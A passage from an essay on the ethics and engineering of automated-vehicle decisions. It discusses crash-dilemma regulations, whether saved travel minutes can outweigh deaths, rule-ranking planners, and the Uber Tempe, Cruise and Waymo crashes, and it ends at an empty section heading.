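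Paulo and colleagues rely partly on Bigman and Gray's finding that 81.6% of people wanted to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer thinks they reversed the figures, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. The other results they report make this unlikely. Bigman and Gray's first study worded the options differently, and only 39.7% chose equal treatment over saving more lives. The new wording made equal treatment less popular when the choice was between young and old, so it would be odd if the same wording doubled support for equal treatment when the choice was between more and fewer lives.

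### Rules in the EU, Britain and the UN

Other official texts say less about dilemmas, and most treat reducing harm overall separately from choosing whom to hit.

| Text | Reducing harm overall | Choosing whom to hit by number |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission, 2017 | Permits programming for fewer injuries | Forbids it, but leaves some cases open |
| German Road Traffic Act, 2021 | Requires it | Doesn't mention numbers |
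| EU expert report, 2020 | Also wants harm shared more fairly | Neither requires nor forbids it |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Requires it as a general aim | Ignores it |
| UN Regulation 157 | Allows a swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking | Forbids swerving into anyone |

An independent expert group reported to the European Commission in 2020. According to Robinson and colleagues, it recommended handling dilemmas "by principles of risk distribution and shared ethical principles", without a formula for whom to hit. Under the report, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the report's main ethical and legal principles in everything that led up to the crash. Acceptability therefore depends on how the car was driving rather than how many people died. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what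 the car should do in the last second before a crash.

The group also wanted cars to even out the harm that different types of road user suffer relative to their time on the road. Motorcyclists are among the most exposed, so this would be a reason to give them more room in ordinary traffic. Robinson and colleagues warn against applying this principle during a crash, because a car might then hit people for choosing a safer way to travel.

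Britain's Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This is a general standard, and the Act has no rule for choosing between victims. A fleet could meet the standard whether its cars counted lives in a crash or simply braked.

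UN Regulation 157 is the most specific. It applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which can require the driver to take over. According to Hölzer, it allows a car to swerve to avoid a crash only under three conditions. The swerve must be at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and for other road users, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The car can compare the risks of swerving and braking, but it can't swerve into one person to avoid hitting five, even if the comparison favors swerving.

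Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the review as a doctoral student, argues from such rules that braking should be the default in every crash. A car that swerves may lose grip, roll over or hit someone it hasn't detected, while braking adds fewer new dangers. Hölzer applies this to fully driverless cars too, since a person who has to take control just before a collision can't do anything useful.

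A utilitarian could accept this default for most crashes, and would object only when a car had good evidence that hitting one person would save several others. Under the UN conditions, the car would still have to brake. People would sometimes die as a result, but people would also die if cars were allowed to break the rule, since they would sometimes act on false alarms.

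## Whether minutes saved for many can outweigh one death

A car that brakes in every uncertain situation will make its passengers late. Himmelreich thinks ordinary situations like this, such as a crosswalk with a poor view or a left turn across oncoming traffic, deserve more attention than crash dilemmas. Suryana and colleagues describe the crosswalk as a choice between slowing down for a pedestrian who may not be there and keeping speed, which puts any pedestrian at greater risk. Human drivers make this choice by feel, but a carmaker has to write down an answer.

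Every choice of speed or following distance trades travel time against the risk of a death. On a 10-kilometre trip, driving at 40 kilometres an hour instead of 50 adds three minutes. Following the car ahead by two seconds instead of one delays a passenger by only a second, but a lane full of cars spaced this way carries fewer people an hour. The life-counting rule counts only deaths, so it leaves out these effects. Utilitarian aggregation in general has to include them, because each lost minute is a small harm and a fleet can cause a great many.

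### Twenty-one million minutes

Suppose someone who dies on the road would otherwise have lived another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes. If a minute counts the same whoever loses it, saving one minute on each of 22 million trips outweighs that death. A fleet making a million trips a week would make that many in about five months.

This treats a minute in a slow car as if it were a minute of being dead, which is unfair to slow cars. Official prices come from a different comparison. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides from the US Department of Transportation for people applying for freight and highway grants, values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80 and the prevention of one death at $13.7 million. One death therefore balances

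$$\frac{13{,}700{,}000}{21.80/60} \approx 37.7 \text{ million minutes}$$

or about 72 years of non-stop travel. (The value of a life has since gone up to $14.2 million in USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, but that is for 2025 and the travel-time figure is for 2024.) The answer also depends on the kind of minute. A table by California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), gives the federal rate for personal trips between cities as $28.20 an hour, which brings the number down to 29 million. It adds that time spent waiting for public transport should count double, which brings the local figure down to 19 million.

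In the slides' worked example, a bridge or underpass replaces a rail crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes on average and seven people have died in ten years. The time saved is worth $403,155 a year and the lives saved $9.59 million a year, so preventing deaths accounts for 96% of the benefit. The time saved would be worth as much as the lives only if about 24,000 cars a day waited there.

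The "value of a statistical life" reflects what people give up for small reductions in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death. The official prices imply that saving a minute is worth an extra risk of death of about 27 in a billion. For someone travelling alone, driving at 40 instead of 50 on that 10-kilometre trip would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a death by more than about 80 in a billion.

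White (2016), in *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, rejects the suggestion that a single minute is too short to be worth anything. Nobody has found a reliable threshold below which time stops mattering, and large savings are made up of small ones. If ten road improvements each save a commuter one minute, an analyst who values single minutes at nothing would count the whole ten-minute saving as worthless.

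White also points out that business travellers who can work on the way gain little from arriving sooner. People in a driverless car can work or sleep, so a designer who values their time as if they were driving will probably value it too highly.

### The man in the transmitter room

Scanlon gives a well-known example against adding up small benefits in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed a man named Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait.

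Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. Adding up the harms can't justify that for every audience size. If an hour of such pain were as bad as a million people each missing fifteen minutes of football, Jones would have to wait whenever the audience was larger than a million. Scanlon instead compares people's complaints one at a time, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's. Taurek made a similar point about deaths, that nobody suffers the sum of them, and it also applies to the 37.7 million minutes, since no one person loses them all.

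But comparing complaints strictly one at a time goes too far. It would mean saving one person from death instead of a million from paralysis, because no single person facing paralysis has as much to lose. Most people want to add up the complaints of those facing paralysis but not those of the football fans.

### Adding up only the serious harms

*Limited aggregation* permits adding up harms only if each one is serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake. Scanlon calls such harms "relevant" to the larger one. Voorhoeve (2014) defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* On this version, saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one person from death, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot.

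Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out how limited aggregation works. Everyone with something to gain has a claim to be helped. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

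Suppose a city can spend its road budget on a change that will save one person's life, or on another that will save fifty people from losing a leg and a million people from losing a minute. Under Voorhoeve's principle, the fifty legs count against the life and may well outweigh it. The lost minutes would not count even if a billion people each lost one.

Voorhoeve drops these claims because, as Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* summarises the argument, a claim is irrelevant if its owner couldn't permissibly put it ahead of the competing one. Perhaps someone may save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, but nobody may let a stranger die to reach the office a minute earlier. That seems right, and it explains the transmitter room case better than any exchange rate between pain and football does.

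### Groups with mixed injuries

The examples that make limited aggregation attractive usually have one kind of harm on each side. Tomlin shows that the principle becomes ambiguous when a group contains people with different injuries, as the groups on either side of a car often would.

In Tomlin's case, severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild ones outweigh one severe one. To illustrate, a death could count for 95 points, a severe impairment for 10 and a mild one for 1.1. Group A is one dying person and group B is ten people facing severe impairment, so B outweighs A by 100 points to 95. Tomlin then adds ten people facing mild impairment to each group.

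| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death = 95 | 10 severe = 100 |
| After adding ten mild impairments to each | 95 + 11 = 106 | 100 (the mild ones don't count) |

The mild impairments in group A count because they are weighed against severe ones, while those in group B don't count because they are weighed against a death. Adding the same mild impairments to both groups therefore changes which group takes priority.

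A defender could instead measure every claim against the strongest one on either side, but this has a worse result, because adding a dying person to a group can make that group lose. For example, a hundred mild impairments (110 points) outweigh ten severe ones (100 points). If a dying person joins the hundred, the mild impairments become irrelevant beside that death, and the group's total falls to 95, which is less than the other group's 100.

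Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that every version of limited aggregation faces a dilemma. Hart explains the dilemma with four harms: death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Each harm is as bad as two of the next one down, and all except losing a finger are relevant to death.

| Choice | One side | Other side | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The five |
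| Second | 100 paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The thousand |
| Both together | 1 death, 100 paraplegia | 5 lost limbs, 1,000 lost fingers | The one and the hundred |

The two groups would each win separately but lose when merged, because the thousand lost fingers no longer count once a life is at stake. Some versions of the view avoid the reversal in this example but have a stranger result. On these versions, we should save one dying person over a thousand people losing fingers, but we should save the thousand instead if a hundred people losing limbs joined the dying person and only five people losing limbs joined the thousand.

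Hart agrees that the second result is devastating but thinks a careful version can avoid it. Every version has some form of the reversal, which Hart defends by comparing it to picking football teams. One team can have the better player in every position and still lose, because players affect how well others play. Claims might affect each other too, as when a death makes a lost finger matter less.

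This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve software. A carmaker that considered two updates at separate meetings could reach the opposite decision from one that considered them together, even though the same people would be hurt. Adding everything up avoids this problem. Few people would accept for that reason alone that millions of saved minutes can outweigh one death, but consistency is an advantage in a rule that thousands of machines will follow.

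### Accepting a tiny risk beforehand

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) uses risk to give a further argument against limited aggregation. Suppose a slightly faster driving style saves each passenger one minute but adds a 1 in 50 million chance that the passenger will die. Most people would accept that risk for themselves, just as they cross busy roads to get better coffee. But over 100 million trips, about two passengers will die and the others will each save a minute. If saved minutes are irrelevant when weighed against deaths, the carmaker must not use this driving style, even though every passenger would have been reasonable to choose it.

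The philosopher Johann Frick's answer, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), is to judge a policy *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be hurt. Each passenger then weighs a 20-in-a-billion risk of death against a minute of their own time, so the choice doesn't require adding up many people's minutes to outweigh one person's death. At the official prices, a minute is worth a risk of 27 in a billion, which is more than the risk each passenger takes.

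Frick illustrates the difference with a hypothetical virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed limb. A second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A parent thinking only of their own child could reasonably choose the second, though about a thousand children will die. A third vaccine also leads to a thousand deaths, but doctors already know which children it won't protect. The parents of those children have an overwhelming objection, since their children are certain to die so that others can keep the use of a limb.

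Jones is like the children in the third group. Scanlon also discusses building transmission towers to improve reception, work in which some workers will predictably get hurt. Building the towers seems acceptable if the workers are properly protected, but leaving Jones under the equipment doesn't. The ex ante view explains this difference while still allowing television broadcasting.

### When the passenger gains and the cyclist doesn't

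The ex ante argument works best if the person who saves the minute also takes the risk. On the road, these are often different people. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist sooner saves the car's passenger one minute each time and adds 10 in a billion to the cyclist's chance of death. At the official prices, someone who both drives and cycles gains overall if they are overtaken on a bicycle fewer than about 2.7 times for each time they overtake in a car, and loses if it happens more often. Someone who only cycles takes the risk without saving any time.

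As with someone who always drives alone, the bargain isn't in that person's interest. They may still be safer than they were among human drivers, but they could have had the safer cars without the hurried overtaking. Children who live on a street that commuters use as a short cut have the same complaint.

The argument also fails once a particular person is in serious danger. For a plan that unfolds in stages, Frick requires each stage to be justifiable to the people it affects, given what is known by then. In Kamm's example, an ambulance never brakes for pedestrians, and this policy lowers everyone's risk in advance. But the policy fails Frick's test when a pedestrian is standing in front of the ambulance, because her life is at stake and braking would delay the patient by only a few seconds.

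For ordinary cars, adding up minutes still favors protecting the person at risk. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying if it doesn't slow down, and slowing down delays everyone affected by five seconds. At the official prices, removing her risk is worth about 3,800 minutes, so the car should slow down unless it would delay more than 45,000 people. In Scanlon's case, millions of television viewers can be waiting on one man, but a car never delays anything like that many people. The numbers become large enough only when someone sets a rule for a whole fleet, and nobody knows then who the victims will be. Scanlon's case is therefore a powerful objection to adding up small benefits in principle, but a weaker objection to pricing time in a car.

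The ex ante view has a problem too. If only individual prospects mattered, a mining company should spend its whole safety budget on rescuing one trapped miner, even if the money would otherwise prevent several deaths among miners who each face a small risk. Frick accepts that total welfare also matters and treats justifiability to each person as one consideration among others.

### Safety before everything

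A simpler way to stop minutes from outweighing deaths is to give safety absolute priority, so that the car compares delays only between equally safe paths. Applied strictly, this rule would keep the car parked, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. The life-counting rule has the same result if the designer counts only the deaths the car might cause and includes staying at home as an option.

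Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) give a small example of the problem in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*. A car comes up behind a pedestrian on the pavement who might step into the road. It can crawl along behind her, stopping often, or pass quickly and risk a collision. A program that minimises penalties may instead keep the car stationary, because a stationary car incurs none.

A utilitarian who counts only deaths still has a reason not to make driverless taxis crawl, because customers would go back to driving themselves and more people would die. But this only requires the taxis to be fast enough to keep their customers, and it leaves out the time of people who would put up with a slow car.

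Kraus and colleagues would borrow a test from negligence law, known as the Hand formula. A person may be liable for failing to take a precaution if its burden, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

In their example, a child runs after a ball in a quiet street. The burden of stopping abruptly, which includes delay and discomfort, is 28,000. The expected loss from carrying on is 1,162,965, so the car should have stopped. On a busy highway, the vehicle behind would probably hit the car if it stopped abruptly, so the burden rises to 1,878,000 and exceeds the expected loss of 868,190.

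Both verdicts are plausible, but the first depends on the child being in obvious danger. The example values a death at 1,869,000, so the burden of stopping equals 1.5% of a death. If the child had a 1% chance of dying and no other injury was possible, carrying on would be acceptable under the formula. At USDOT's values, 1.5% of a death is equivalent to more than half a million minutes, which is absurdly high for one sudden stop in an empty street. The figures are only illustrations, but a badly chosen value for braking in a car's planner would lead to the same mistake on real roads.

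### Rules in order of priority

Engineers can avoid measuring everything on one scale by ranking their rules. Andrea Censi and colleagues described such a system, a *rulebook*, in "Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" (2019), and used it in nuTonomy's driverless cars. Every possible outcome gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for keeping it. If the rules form a single ranked list, the car compares two paths by the highest rule on which their scores differ and ignores the rules below it.

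Take the cyclist and the double yellow lines in the scene that Suryana and colleagues showed their experts. The trip should take 20 minutes, and the cyclist is going at half the car's speed. Staying behind for a tenth of the distance would therefore cost two minutes. One possible ordering, with invented scores, looks like this:

| Rule, highest first | Stay behind | Squeeze past | Cross the lines |
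|---|---|---|---|
| Hit nobody (severity) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1.5 metres from cyclists (metres short) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Don't cross solid lines (seconds across) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Don't lose time (minutes lost) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Squeezing past does worse than staying behind on the second rule, and crossing the lines does worse on the third, so the car stays behind. It would stay behind for an hour if the road were long enough. If the rule about time ranked above the rule about lines, the car would overtake, but it would also cross solid lines to save a single second. The designer could split the rule about time, putting "don't lose more than a minute" above the rule about lines and any shorter delay below it. The car would then overtake in this case and wait in most others.

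The experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues wanted something close to that. From the interviews, the researchers drew up thirteen categories of reasons that a car should respond to, from moral principles down to moment-by-moment control. Their framework lets the car depart from the letter of the law when obeying it would undermine something more important. A rulebook can represent this, and an investigator can see which rule determined the car's choice. Censi and colleagues also leave some rules unranked relative to each other, which avoids false precision but can leave the car with no single best path.

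A rulebook can count lives. Its top rule could be to minimize the sum of expected deaths and serious injuries, with lost time ranked lower. This resembles limited aggregation, since serious harms add up and lost minutes matter only when options tie on serious harm.

The table leaves out small probabilities, which cause the most trouble. Every real path carries some chance of hitting someone. If the top rule ranks paths by that risk, the car must choose a path with a risk of 4.000 in a billion over one with 4.001, however much time the second would save. The lower rules then hardly ever affect the choice, and the top rule again keeps the car in the garage.

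Suppose the designer treats two risks as equal if they differ by no more than 5 in a billion. The car can wait a minute at no risk, pass after half a minute at a risk of 4 in a billion, or pass at once at a risk of 8 in a billion. Passing after half a minute beats waiting the full minute, because the risks count as equal and it is faster. Passing at once beats passing after half a minute for the same reason. But waiting the full minute beats passing at once, because their risks differ by 8 in a billion, so the car has no best option.

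Fixed bands, such as 0 to 5 and 5 to 10 deaths per billion overtakings, would end the cycle. But the car would then raise the risk from 0.1 to 4.9 to save one second, and refuse to raise it from 4.9 to 5.1 to save an hour. The first choice would kill nearly five more people per billion overtakings without breaking any rule. A weighted sum handles small probabilities far better, because a small difference in risk has a small effect on the score. The Munich planner, which combines a ceiling on risk with a penalty for lost progress, keeps that advantage for everyday risks.

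Putting a price on time also settles whether the car in the first example should wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone by. Passing on the middle line meant 6 expected deaths per billion overtakings. If waiting is safe, a car with one passenger should wait up to 14 seconds at the official prices, which is usually long enough for one oncoming car to pass. If the designer counts the cyclist's share of the risk three times, because she gains nothing from the car's hurry, the limit becomes 27 seconds.

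Both answers are sensible, but the answer would change for a driverless bus with forty passengers. Their lost time adds up forty times as fast as one person's, so if the bus faced the same risks, it should wait only a third of a second without the extra weight for the cyclist. A rule about passing distance, ranked above lost time, would at least give the cyclist the same room however many people were delayed behind her.

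## Crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica

A car can't give a cyclist more room, or decide how long to wait behind her, until its software has detected her and predicted roughly where she is going. Mistakes in detection and prediction explain more about the best-known driverless crashes than any choice between victims does. In Tempe, Arizona, Uber's test car detected a woman but didn't predict that she would cross its path. In San Francisco, a Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. In Santa Monica, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had been hidden behind stopped traffic.

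### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table summarizes the log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

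| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
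| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever Uber's software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

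The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance, and the software permitted up to 7. But counting expected deaths would not have made the car brake. The software predicted that Herzberg would stay outside the car's path, so her share of the total would have been close to zero.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that was no longer possible. A rule of counting lives would probably have allowed the plan too, since steering around a stationary object looks safe.

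The software then detected an emergency but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would set off violent manoeuvres. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning, and she had been looking down towards her phone. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

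At this point, minimising expected harm would have been better than Uber's rule, because a slower impact does less harm even if nothing can prevent it. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have brought the impact below 20 mph and given her nearly half a second longer to get clear. (That assumes the brakes worked at full strength immediately. At the software's own limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.)

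The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. This ordinary safety feature didn't need to compare one person's life with another's.

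The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Relying on a human to catch the software's mistakes is still common. In October 2026 a Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California, reportedly while in "Full Self-Driving" mode with a human driver (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Whether that crash resembles the one in Tempe depends on what the software had detected and when.

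### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report: the car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position. As a result, it kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

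Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, since a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here the car could only stay or move, and a careful calculation would have shown that staying was safer. If staying has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a death, and moving with the pedestrian underneath has a 1 in 5 chance of killing her, then moving is worse whenever the chance that she is underneath exceeds 1 in 20,000. A car that has hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her should put that chance far higher.

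So counting expected harm could have prevented the dragging, but only if the software had included the possibility that someone was under the car. A designer who has thought of that possibility can also write a simpler rule that a car must not move after hitting a person until somebody has checked underneath it.

Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm Cruise hired to review its response had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its published report left out General Motors' internal discussions. These limits matter more for judging the companies' conduct than for the technical findings. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had allegedly failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Hiding such information would also distort any later estimate of how dangerous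 a manoeuvre is.

A crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in almost the same way. An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had been travelling at about 24 mph and slowed before contact, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Citing the police account, Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, reported that both vehicles stopped. The pedestrian died in hospital, and police said nobody was at fault.

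The Dallas crash was worse if judged only by deaths, but stopping and staying stopped was the better response because it avoided a second injury that the car could have caused. Anyone checking a fleet's decisions has to consider the risks the cars took as well as who died.

### A child between stopped cars

The Santa Monica crash happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. A Waymo had just dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school and turned, now empty, into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front.

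According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and hit the student near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane until a remote worker, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the side of the road.

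Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. On this account, the software didn't misidentify anything in the sensors' view. The car also had little room to steer. Stopped vehicles filled the lane to its left, and the girl was running toward its right, so steering right might have followed her. Braking was the best option whether or not the software was designed to minimize deaths or injuries.

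Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the model puts the human in "this same situation", which means already driving at 17 mph. The comparison therefore reflects the car's quick reactions but doesn't test whether it should have been driving more slowly outside a school.

That matters a great deal, because the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. If braking takes a car from speed $v_0$ to speed $v$ over a distance $d$ at a constant deceleration $a$, then

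$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

Slowing from 17 mph to 6 fixes the last term at 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, other starting speeds give these results:

| Speed before braking | Speed on impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | The car stops short |

The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, so the car was well below it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet earlier, and on these figures a car going 15 mph would not have hit her. This simple calculation ignores how a lower speed would have changed the timing, but it shows that driving two miles an hour slower could have prevented the collision.

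Adding up the expected harm could have justified the lower speed. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes 1.8 seconds longer. At the official American values for time and life, that delay is worthwhile if it removes a risk of death of at least 0.8 in a billion for each person delayed, and this car had no passenger. If a child ran out once in every 100,000 such passes, and the lower speed reduced the child's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, driving slower would remove a risk of death of 10 in a billion per pass, not counting injuries.

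Adding up the risks to people works only if the sum includes people the car can't see. A planner that counts only the people it has detected gives an SUV the same score whether or not a child is hidden behind it. School hours, a queue of cars and other children nearby are evidence that someone may appear, but the designer has to build that evidence into the estimate.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is examining the same earlier decision. It opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Police emphasised that the student had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may affect who was at fault,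 but children do this often enough for a carmaker to plan for it. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026.

### Three people at 20% confidence

None of these cars faced the choice philosophers usually discuss, but a future car might, and it would have to rely on the same kind of estimates. Suppose a car's sensors report three people ahead with 20% confidence. The car can avoid them only by swerving into one person who is certainly there, and anyone it hits at full speed will die.

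If $p$ is the chance that the three are real, staying on course leads to $3p$ expected deaths and swerving leads to one, so the break-even point is $p = 1/3$. At $p = 20\%$ the car should stay on course, because 0.6 expected deaths is fewer than one. If the car might only injure the people it hits, the break-even point is the same as long as each person hit is equally likely to die whether the car stays or swerves. The third column of the table adds the option of braking in lane, assuming that each of the three, if real, would then have a 20% chance of dying.

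| Confidence that the three are there | Stay at full speed | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 33⅓% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |

If braking isn't an option, a detector that reports a 40% chance that the three people are there, when the true chance is 20%, changes the car's decision. The car calculates 1.2 expected deaths for staying and swerves, when the correct figure is 0.6. If braking is an option, no error in the detector's confidence changes the decision, because braking is better than swerving even if the three people are certainly there.

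The sensors also affect how much the single person counts. If the car is only 60% confident that she exists, swerving counts as 0.6 expected deaths and the break-even point for the three falls to 20%. She is in as much danger as before, but the car gives her less protection because it recognises her less well. A rule that gives every life equal weight can therefore discriminate in practice, for instance against somebody in dark clothes or pushing a bicycle at night.

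### Acting on small differences

A mistake near the break-even point does little harm in a single crash because the two options are almost equally bad. If the true confidence is 34%, staying leads to only 0.02 more expected deaths than swerving. This is a fair defence of acting on small differences, and it would be enough if the errors were small and affected every option equally.

Cars brake in lane every day, so engineers have plenty of data on the results, but emergency swerves are rare and their dangers are harder to estimate. A planner that compares many paths is also likely to choose one whose danger it has underestimated.

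Suppose braking would lead to 0.9 expected deaths and the car estimates this exactly. It also considers ten swerves. Each would lead to 1.0 expected deaths, but the car's estimates for them scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any one swerve has a 37% chance of looking better than braking. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten looks better is 99%, so the car nearly always swerves even though every swerve is worse. Neighbouring paths share many errors, so the actual chance would lie between 37% and 99%.

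Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A designer can reduce it by distrusting estimates in proportion to how unreliable they are, or by having the car swerve only when the estimates favour swerving by a wide margin. With that margin, the car will sometimes brake when a swerve would have saved someone. But the expected loss is small when the estimates are close, which is also when errors are most likely to have determined which option looks better.

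Small differences also cause problems because the car recalculates several times a second. If its confidence that the three people are there moves back and forth between 30% and 36%, the better non-braking option changes each time. A car that starts to swerve and then turns back may hit someone it would have missed by sticking to either plan. In Tempe, the car's classification of Herzberg changed several times in just over a second, and its plan to steer around her lasted about a third of a second.

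### Why braking tolerates mistakes

Braking in lane helps whoever is ahead, however many people there are and whether the software has identified a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object. It also gives everyone more time. In most of the simulations, Volvo's system avoided Herzberg because the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. These engineering reasons for staying in lane match what people in surveys tend to prefer.

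A false alarm also does much less harm if the car brakes than if it swerves into somebody. Suppose that an unnecessary hard stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the vehicle behind, and that braking for a real pedestrian raises her chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Braking then saves lives on average if the chance that she is real exceeds 1 in 50,000, while the swerve in the last example required a chance of 1 in 3. Braking might still be right even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

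Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, because a car that braked hard for every 1 in 50,000 risk would be very unpleasant to ride in, and other vehicles would keep running into it. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to sudden braking. But a car can slow gently when it is unsure and brake harder as its confidence grows. In Tempe, moderate braking would have been enough if it had started early. Braking is also much easier to undo than a swerve into another lane.

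Braking on ice, or with a lorry close behind on a fast road, may do more harm than moving into an empty lane. If the next lane is free, steering around a pedestrian doesn't trade anybody's life for hers, but the car needs clear evidence from its sensors that the lane is free. In one of the Uber incidents, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was probably better than a head-on collision.

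### Calibrated estimates and unrecognised errors

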